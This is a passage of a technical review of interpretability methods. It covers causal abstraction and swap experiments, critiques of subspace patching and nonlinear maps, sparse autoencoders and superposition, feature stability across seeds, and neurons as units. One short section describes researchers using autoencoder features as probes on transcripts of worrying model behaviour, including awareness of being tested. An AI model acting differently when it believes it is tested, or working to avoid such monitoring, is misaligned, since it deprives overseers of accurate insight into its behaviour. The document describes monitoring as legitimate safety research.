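Several familiar methods are special cases of the swap formula. If P is the identity, the formula is ordinary activation patching. If P projects onto the refusal direction and h_source is replaced with zero, the formula removes that direction from the activation, as Arditi and colleagues did. If the whole second term is a fixed vector αv, the formula is steering. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) work out which algorithm each kind of experiment tests.

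| Method | New value of the activation | Algorithm under test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The component's value on a source input | The input sets a variable, which sets the output |
| Distributed alignment search | The source value inside a learned subspace | Any algorithm with named variables |
| Ablation | Zero, a mean or a value from another input | The input sets the output, and a switch can degrade it |
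| Steering | The old value plus a fixed vector | Whatever change the vector is supposed to make |

The algorithm for ablation has a binary variable for whether a concept has been erased, but no variable for the concept itself. An ablation can therefore show that a model uses a concept such as grammatical gender, but not how.

Steering is weaker evidence about normal computation than a swap. Suppose the toy network's output were 2 · ReLU(a − 1) + c, where c is 0 on every input. Adding 5 to c would raise the output by 5, so c would work as a steering direction. But swapping c between two inputs would change nothing, because c is 0 on both. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues conclude that successful swaps imply control over the network, but that researchers can control a network without having found how it reasons.

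Other methods fit into causal abstraction with some adjustment. Path patching is a swap nested inside another swap, and integrated gradients are a way to calculate a swap's effect that takes more computation. A probe supplies a direction that researchers can test with a swap. A sparse autoencoder would give an exact change of coordinates if it reconstructed activations perfectly, but it never does in practice.

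The common notation makes clear the claim behind each experiment, but it doesn't specify which coordinates to use. The main objections to causal abstraction start from that choice.

### Swaps that work through an unused pathway

The argument from a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to an algorithm has two steps. First, if swapping a subspace's values between inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts, the subspace carries the corresponding variable when the network runs normally. Second, if every variable passes this test, the network implements the algorithm.

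In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that the swap does not show what happens in normal operation. Changing a subspace can alter the output as if a feature had changed, but through what they call a "dormant parallel pathway".

A hidden state with three coordinates (m, u, d) is enough to produce the effect. The output is m + 2d, and the state is (1, 1, 0) when a concept is present and (−1, −1, 0) when it is absent. The network thus uses m, ignores u, and would respond to d if d ever changed. Suppose the concept is absent in the base and present in the source, and we swap along the direction (0, 1, 1). The two states differ by 2 in u and by 0 in d, and the projection splits this difference equally, adding 1 to each. The new state is (−1, 0, 1), so the output changes from −1 to 1, as it would if the concept were present, even though m, the only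 coordinate the network normally uses, has not changed. The swap works equally well in the other direction, so IIA is 100%.

Neither u nor d could do this alone, because u differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, while d can affect the output but has the same value for all the inputs. A learned direction can combine them, and DAS training favors such a combination because its objective depends only on the output.

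In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even intuitive, desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and his co-authors trained and evaluated their subspaces. Makelov and his co-authors had asked for additional evidence that a patched subspace is faithful, without rejecting subspace patching altogether.

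One such check is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and repeat the swap. In the small example, removing this part from (0, 1, 1) leaves only d, and the swap stops working. The direction (1, 1, 0) also includes the useless coordinate u, but its swap still works because m remains. So an inactive part does not by itself discredit a direction. The check is less clear-cut in a real model, where hardly any direction has exactly zero effect, so researchers have to choose a cutoff.

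### Maps that do the computing themselves

A rotation is only one way to choose new coordinates, and the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under this definition, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task.

Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
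- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign some to each variable of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network shows roughly how the trick works. Every input has its own hidden state, so a flexible map can act as a lookup table. It gives the state for (1, 2, 3) a coordinate S = 3, whether or not the network ever computed that sum. After a swap sets this coordinate to 9, the map can turn the result back into any spare hidden state from which the network outputs 12, so the test succeeds even though the map has done the addition.

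Sutter and his co-authors also trained such maps. They used the name-completion task IOI and an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The models were from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the nonlinear map was an invertible neural network. It reached 100% IIA even on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. These models don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. On the equality task, rotations make the equalities easy to swap in the first layer and hard to swap in the third. This pattern had looked like a finding, but it disappears with nonlinear maps, which give close to perfect IIA in every layer.

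However, maps trained with one set of names had low IIA when tested with another. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs. Success on new names is therefore much better evidence than success on new sentences with the old names. But even if a linear map worked on new names, the result would still depend on assuming that the network represents the variable linearly.

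### What could justify a linear map

The obvious reply to the theorem is to forbid powerful maps, usually by allowing only rotations. Some evidence supports this choice. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear map's IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it too can learn part of the task.

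A second reason, which also underlies linear probes, is that the next layer can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. That makes linear variables likely but not necessary, since several layers together can read a nonlinear code. Sutter and his co-authors cite several studies that found such codes. *Causal Abstraction* treats the right coordinates as an empirical question and warns against building linearity into the theory.

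A linear map can also do the computation itself when the algorithm is linear. Suppose a layer holds x, y and z in separate coordinates and the rest of the network adds them. A swap along the direction (1, 1, 0), from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), gives (4, 5, 3) and an output of 12. Such swaps succeed for every pair of inputs, so DAS would find S = x + y in the layer, and it would find x + z and y + z there too. All three algorithms would have perfect IIA, although the layer does no addition. The follow-up search that exposed BERT's word store can't help, because a single direction has no smaller parts. The equality result is harder to attribute to the map, since no rotation can compute whether two objects are equal.

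Probing involved the same trade-off between strong and weak probes, and control tasks measured the problem but didn't settle which probes to use. The equivalent control for causal abstraction is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and count only the IIA above what the map reaches there. Geiger and his co-authors ran an early version of this with DAS in 2023. DAS did no better than chance on small random networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. So even a rotation needs the control when the hidden space is large, as it is in every current language model.

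### A proposal about the form of the variables

A theory of how models arrange information would give a better reason for choosing one kind of map. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose one based on fillers and roles. A filler is a piece of content, such as "actor", and a role is the position it occupies, such as the subject of a sentence. Each has a vector, and the model's activation is

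h = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role. The fixed matrix W and fixed vector b then turn the resulting table into an activation.

Suppose "actor" is (2, 1), "chef" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). For "the actor will see the chef", leaving out the verb, the sum is a table whose first column is (2, 1) and whose second column is (1, 3). For "the chef will see the actor", the columns are swapped. If the model simply added the two word vectors, both sentences would give (3, 4), so the result wouldn't show who saw whom.

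Several methods follow from this equation. Multiplying the table by (1, 0) returns the subject, so a probe for the subject undoes W, extracts that column and compares it with the known fillers. A sparse autoencoder gets one feature for each pair of filler and role. Patching a different subject into a sentence changes the activation by

W((f_new − f_old) ⊗ r_subject)

Zhang and McCoy fitted the equation to Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, using the activation at the full stop after a short sentence. The equation explained more than 60% of the variance in each model. Probes built from the fitted vectors were about as accurate as trained ones. In patching experiments, activations built with the equation had almost the same effects as real ones across layers and positions, with correlations above 0.999.

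The patching result tests the equation less strictly than that figure suggests, because each constructed activation starts from a real one and changes only the predicted difference. The equation doesn't have to account for the rest of the vector. The sentences all follow one template, with 77 occupations and five verbs, and the researchers specified the roles by hand. Results on such uniform sentences can't establish that models store a paragraph this way.

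The proposal provides candidate variables for causal abstraction (the filler of each role) and a linear way to swap them. It doesn't yet justify the linear constraint, because the linearity of W is an assumption of the equation. It also doesn't explain what the model does with a subject once it has one, so an algorithm for answering "who was seen?" would still need its own test.

### When nobody has supplied the algorithm

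Every test in this section begins with an algorithm that a person thought of. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case where the natural guess would have been wrong. Researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A person might add the digits and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. The researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

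A causal abstraction test could have ruled out the carrying method but would have helped little in finding the right algorithm. DAS searches over subspaces for a given variable, and nobody has a comparable search over variables. The number of possible algorithms is enormous, and a low IIA may mean that the algorithm is wrong, that the researcher chose the wrong layer, or that the map was too weak. A larger search would also produce more accidental matches, and even without them, several algorithms can fit the same network.

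Networks like the modular adder would be good tests of a solution, because researchers now know what they compute. A discovery method would have to recover the angles without any hint about Fourier transforms and predict the results of swaps it had not used. It should also find no algorithm when run on the same network with random weights. Only the swap and random-weight checks would be available for a large language model, because no one has the answer to compare against.

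## Sparse features and superposition

Causal abstraction requires someone to name the variables in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most widely used attempt to find candidate variables from activations alone. They depend on two hypotheses about how networks store information, and one can be true of a network without the other.

### Two hypotheses

The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction and that an activation is a weighted sum of these directions:

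h = Σᵢ zᵢ aᵢ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. A feature such as "this text is sarcastic" may depend on the text in a complicated way. The hypothesis is only that the step from features to activation is linear.

The superposition hypothesis holds that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. A network with 100 features in 100 perpendicular directions would satisfy the linear hypothesis without superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised both hypotheses.

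The linear hypothesis is hard to test because a failed probe may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) gives an example from a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but accuracy reached 99% when the probes were trained to tell the stones of the player to move from the opponent's.

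Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak version, that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but almost no result could refute the weak one. They conclude that a claim of linearity can be tested only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions at 120 degrees to one another show how superposition can work. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature.

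| Active features | Readings for A, B, C | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference. When two are active, both readings are half what they should be, and when three are active, the directions cancel and every reading is zero. The arrangement is therefore only useful if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, compared with 57% if each is active half the time.

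Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition, using small networks trained to compress features into fewer dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When the features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, it arranged all five as a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real models.

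Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average prediction loss is ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to two situations even without superposition. Some researchers have since argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for such neurons in language models.

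How many features fit also depends on how the model reads them. When A and B are both active at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). No other combination of two features with positive strengths gives that point, so a search over pairs would recover both strengths exactly, while the simple readout halves them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, quantify the difference. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. The number of dimensions that suffices is

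- for a nonlinear readout, proportional to k · log(m/k)
- for a linear readout, proportional to k² · log m

They also prove that a linear readout needs nearly that many. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for a nonlinear readout and quadruples them for a linear one. Either way, the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so large-scale superposition is at least mathematically possible.

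### Learning a dictionary

An SAE tries to recover the features and their directions from a large collection of activations. Its encoder computes the strengths z, and its decoder turns them into a rebuilt activation ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The columns of W_dec, each of length 1, are the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than h has dimensions. The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so that few entries are active at a time. The number λ sets the balance between them. Each activation then splits into

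h = b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + error

where dᵢ is column i of the decoder. The error is often substantial. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured it for public SAEs on three small models, and those with the common TopK design left 6% to 17% of the variance unexplained.

An SAE can reconstruct an activation incorrectly even when every direction in its dictionary is right. In the triangle example, an SAE that uses the simple readout reconstructs only half of the activation when A and B are both active. The penalty adds to the error because it shrinks every active entry. For one feature of strength 1, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2 rather than at z = 1.

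The error can also contain features that the dictionary is too small to include. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, Chris Olah describes a dictionary of 13 million features, with features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. The model also contained information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimates that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, and compares the missing ones to dark matter.

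Newer SAEs avoid the shrinkage by changing which entries stay active. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest positive encoder scores and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE keeps each score that exceeds a threshold learned for that entry. Both still rebuild the same activation, but an entry jumps from zero to a sizeable value when its score crosses the cutoff. Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers and found that removing one feature at the earlier layer changed which features the later SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases.

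A transcoder reads the input of an MLP block and reconstructs the block's output, so its features describe what the block does rather than the state it receives. In the toy network with output 2 · ReLU(a − 1), an SAE would represent the hidden states (0, 0) and (3, 3) with a single entry along (1, 1), which includes b even though the network doesn't use it. A transcoder could reproduce the output with one feature that computes a − 1. But a feature that computes b − 1 fits those two inputs equally well, so passive data still doesn't show whether the network uses a or b.

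A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of feature strengths, with a separate decoder for each layer. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the layers. A feature that stays in the residual stream for ten layers can then have one entry instead of one in each of ten separate SAEs. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models together to see which features the models share.

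### A probe and a steering vector in each entry

Each dictionary entry's encoder weights act as a linear probe followed by a cutoff, and its decoder column, dᵢ, is a candidate steering vector. Changing the strength of entry i from zᵢ to a new value adds (new value − zᵢ) dᵢ to the activation and leaves the reconstruction error unchanged.

The two vectors can differ for the same reason that filters and patterns do. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it separates them even though it points well away from the "cat" direction. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's probe must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but that the features' directions may be strongly correlated with one another.

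Researchers fit an ordinary probe to labels and can select a steering vector for its effect on the output, but they train an SAE using neither labels nor effects. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage because a feature's effect on the output can then serve as an independent check of what the feature seems to mean. They also chose a simple encoder because a stronger method might recover features that the model cannot read.

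### Evidence from use

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The SAEs' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The typical dictionary entry was much easier to interpret, and several entries had specific effects on the output that no single neuron matched. In 2024, Anthropic researchers extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Lee and colleagues recount that raising this feature's strength steered the model's text toward the bridge.

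Stronger evidence comes from a case where researchers didn't know what to look for. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The researchers first tried probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they probed for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. A crosscoder with 10 million features then revealed separate groups of features for the position in the current line, the line width and the number of characters remaining. The Jacobian lens can miss character counts like these.

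By 2026, Anthropic was using SAE features in safety work, according to Der, Kamath and Thompson in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*. Researchers collect transcripts of worrying behaviour, look for active features related to distress or awareness of being tested, and use those features as probes on other transcripts. A drawback is that ordinary SAEs produce a separate list of features for every token, so Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages.

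The comparison of the two kinds of SAE used activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example transcript, an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged SAE's features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with the averaged SAE's features, compared with 95% with the ordinary SAE's.

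### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE recovered the model's own features, retraining it should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match in the other SAE. Two SAEs trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

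Training nine SAEs on the Pythia model still didn't produce a complete list of features, since about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A clear meaning is therefore not evidence that another training run would find the same feature.

The overlap depends on the SAE's design and training. SAEs with the older combination of ReLU and an activity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and longer training increased the overlap. Larger dictionaries and more active entries reduced it, which is discouraging for attempts to find more features by enlarging the dictionary.

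### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its contents. In feature splitting, one entry in a small dictionary becomes several more specific entries in a larger one. Neither size is obviously right, and an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE can break that SAE's features down further.

Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from earlier work with a general feature for words starting with L and a specific one for "lion". The general feature may then not activate on "lion".

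This can lower the training loss. Suppose the activation for "lion" is g + s, where g is a direction for the initial L, s is one for the animal, and the two are perpendicular and have length 1. Two separate entries would each have strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single entry along g + s rebuilds the same activation with strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The general entry for an initial L can stay inactive on "lion" if its encoder uses the weights g − s, which give 1 for other words that start with L and 0 for "lion". The resulting code is sparser, but anyone using the general entry to detect an initial L would miss "lion".

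### Curved features

Some quantities may not correspond to separate directions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each number of characters in the current line, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, which on its own would suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

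Ten features cover this curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, the next from about 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. Their strengths together give the position on the curve. The curve is a compromise between a single straight direction, which would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would take up far too many dimensions. The model uses the curve to predict line breaks. Removing the six dimensions mainly damaged this prediction, and replacing their contents with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

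Whether such curves refute the linear representation hypothesis depends on how "linear" is defined. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some features need several dimensions, and Lee and colleagues count the circles it describes for days and months as counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis. Olah replied that the original definition had mixed up two claims, and revised it to call a representation linear if features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, however many dimensions each has. A circle can meet this definition. An older type of network encodes a token's position by distance from a centre, and that encoding would not be linear because scaling would change its meaning rather than its strength.

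An SAE has a problem under either definition, because each of its entries is a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two good ways for an SAE to represent a curve. A small fixed group of entries can span the whole space containing the curve, or each entry can cover one stretch of it, as in the counting example. In practice they mostly found a mixture of the two, with redundant entries in some places and overly fine ones in others. Changing one such entry pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it, which may be one reason steering with single features is unreliable.

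Bhalla and colleagues also use curves to explain why different random seeds produce different dictionaries. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle. A triangle of entries at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can rebuild every point from at most two of them, and so can a triangle at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The average penalty is the same for both dictionaries. Yet each entry is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's test the dictionaries would share nothing.

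If the data instead came from three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, rarely active together, the penalty would favor the dictionary that matches them, because it would usually need one entry per data point while the rotated dictionary would need two. Sparsity identifies a dictionary only when the data consist of sparsely active directions.

### Stable subspaces and identifiable SAEs

Unstable features may matter less than we would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run with an average probability of about 0.75. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and dictionary and compared only decoder vectors. Most features came back either in nearly every run or in almost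 none.

Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. However, removing a feature that matters only on a few unusual prompts can leave the average loss on ordinary text almost unchanged. Word fragments were mentioned in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. The unstable features spanned similar subspaces from run to run, as the rotated triangles do, but the effective dimension of these subspaces was about 60% of that of the whole activation space, so they narrow down a feature's location only modestly.

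Another reply is to change the SAE until training has only one answer. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that even a fixed dictionary may allow several codes. For example, the point (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also a sum of equal amounts of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). They prove that two SAEs will nearly agree on both dictionary and codes if three conditions hold:

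- Reconstruction is accurate.
- Entries that occur together in the data are close to perpendicular.
- The data contain enough different combinations of entries.

They then added three changes to a TopK SAE, one at a time. The table shows how closely two training runs agreed on which entries were active, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Version | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 |
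| Entries may be negative | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Also penalises entries far from perpendicular | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Also uses a multistep encoder | 0.997 | 0.38 |

The full method almost solves the problem on synthetic data generated from a known dictionary. On the language model, it reconstructs activations best of the four but is slightly less stable than the TopK SAE it was meant to improve. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the training process, which may get stuck in different solutions. Another possibility is that the model's activations are not sparse sums of directions in the way the synthetic data are, in which case better training would not be enough.

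Proofs that SAEs recover the true features need even stronger assumptions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a result by Cui and colleagues for extremely sparse features whose directions have no positive dot products with one another. The triangle's directions meet this condition. But a d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d such directions, so the result covers at most 1,536 features in a 768-dimensional model, far fewer than the dictionaries researchers train usually contain.

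### What would make a dictionary the right one

In the hardest cases, reconstruction and sparsity are not enough to choose between dictionaries. The rotated triangles score equally on both, absorption improves sparsity but makes a feature less accurate, and the multistep encoder improves reconstruction but makes the codes less repeatable. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. They settled for checking whether people can understand when a feature is active, whether its effects fit that understanding, and whether the features together explain much of what the layer does.

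Stability between runs is a reasonable minimum requirement, but it isn't sufficient, because a training method could make the same mistake every time. If the feature for "lion" always absorbs the word's initial L, the dictionary is stable but still misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes another minimum requirement. It compares trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder vectors stay fixed at random values. If a high score is evidence of real features, the trained SAEs should score much higher.

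To settle the question, researchers would need a score that they define before seeing the results and test on networks whose features they know. The score would have to rank the true dictionary above rivals that match it in reconstruction and sparsity but have split, absorbed or rotated entries. It would also have to indicate when a curve is a better description than any list of directions. On a real language model, where nobody knows the true features, the dictionary with the higher score should predict the effects of new interventions better than its rivals.

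## Neurons and weight components as alternative units

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) change with its size, its penalty and often its random seed. A model's neurons don't vary in this way, because they are part of the model. Most researchers had given up on neurons as units of explanation by 2023, but in 2026 several groups argued for returning to them. Others have begun to split up the model's weights instead of its activations.

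### What the nonlinearity singles out

The residual stream has no preferred axes. If we apply the same rotation to every vector that the model adds to the stream, and adjust every matrix that reads from the stream to undo it, the numbers in the stream change but the model's predictions stay the same. There is therefore no more reason to expect the seventh entry of an activation to be meaningful than any other direction.

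Neurons differ from arbitrary directions because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons receive 1 and −1, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so an arbitrary set of directions cannot replace the neurons.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the neurons a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to align with individual neurons. The MLP block's output has no such basis because it has already passed through another matrix. The architecture does not guarantee alignment, so a model could still spread a concept over many neurons or use one neuron for several concepts.

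In many current models, a neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z · σ(z)

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so g acts as a gate. If g · x = 4 and u · x = −2, the activation is about −7.9. If g · x = −4, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only 0.14. The activation scales the neuron's output vector, w, so a neuron with an open gate can push the stream along w in some contexts and along −w in others. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often describe them separately.

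### Why researchers set neurons aside

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In the most famous example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the neurons of their one-layer transformer, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project in the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

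Many researchers still think that each neuron contributes to several features and that its contribution depends on the context. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from this premise. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two further reasons why the field moved away from neurons: representations seem to change from one layer to the next, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

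### Were the classic examples misread?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had drawn the wrong lesson from its early examples. Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, had helped find those examples and had started the OpenAI project. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. A second example involved a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure this interpretation requires.

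Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% were in the modified network, which had the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller networks he found neurons for coarser concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, which split into neurons for specific cars in larger networks. Under superposition, the smaller networks should instead have combined unrelated things in one neuron.

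He thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only in its final form might call its inputs unrelated.

Cammarata has also made preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B. He puts the share of neuron poles with a single main job at about 90%, though many of these also have minor uses close to that job. Another 7% or so do two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. These figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. For example, the weak activations of a neuron for Donald Trump include MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it was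 often detecting that "boat" would come next. His tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

The models, the tools and the standard all changed between the 1.7% and 90% results, so the jump is less dramatic than it looks. Counting poles separately also makes the result look cleaner, because a neuron with unrelated jobs at its positive and negative poles counts as two units with one job each. Recursive generalization is a flexible explanation, since a chain of plausible links can connect almost any two topics. It would be more convincing if researchers could use it to predict a neuron's next offshoot before training produced it. The image-model results are stronger evidence, because Cammarata changed the models' architecture and size and observed what happened to the neurons.

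### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), the technical companion to the essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once. At each layer and token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose by 2.9%. If a model's average loss were 2 nats per token, this increase would multiply the probability of the correct token by about 0.94 on average.

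This result depends on the choice of axes. If four neurons have the activations (10, 0, 0, 0), keeping only the largest activation loses nothing. In suitably rotated coordinates, the same vector is (5, 5, 5, 5), and keeping only one entry loses three quarters of its squared length. A few strong neurons can therefore carry most of the signal even when a few arbitrary directions could not.

Next, Tigges and colleagues studied what the strong activations are for. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then clustered these small circuits into modes. Each mode is a group of cases in which the neuron does the same computation. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

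AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues checked the descriptions in three ways:

- Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The judge also predicted the neuron's activation at each token. Using these predictions in place of the real activations, where the neuron is strongly active, undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
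- From the description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is easy to pass, because even a vague description such as "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from random text. The simulation test is harder, because the predictions must be close enough to restore what the neuron does for the model. But none of the three tests alone shows that neurons are better units than other directions, since a capable agent might describe the strongest activations of any direction equally well. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Tigges and colleagues therefore need to compare neurons with random directions, and their study includes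 such baselines. If random directions scored as well as neurons, the scores would be due to the agents' ability rather than the choice of neurons as units.

### Small circuits made of neurons

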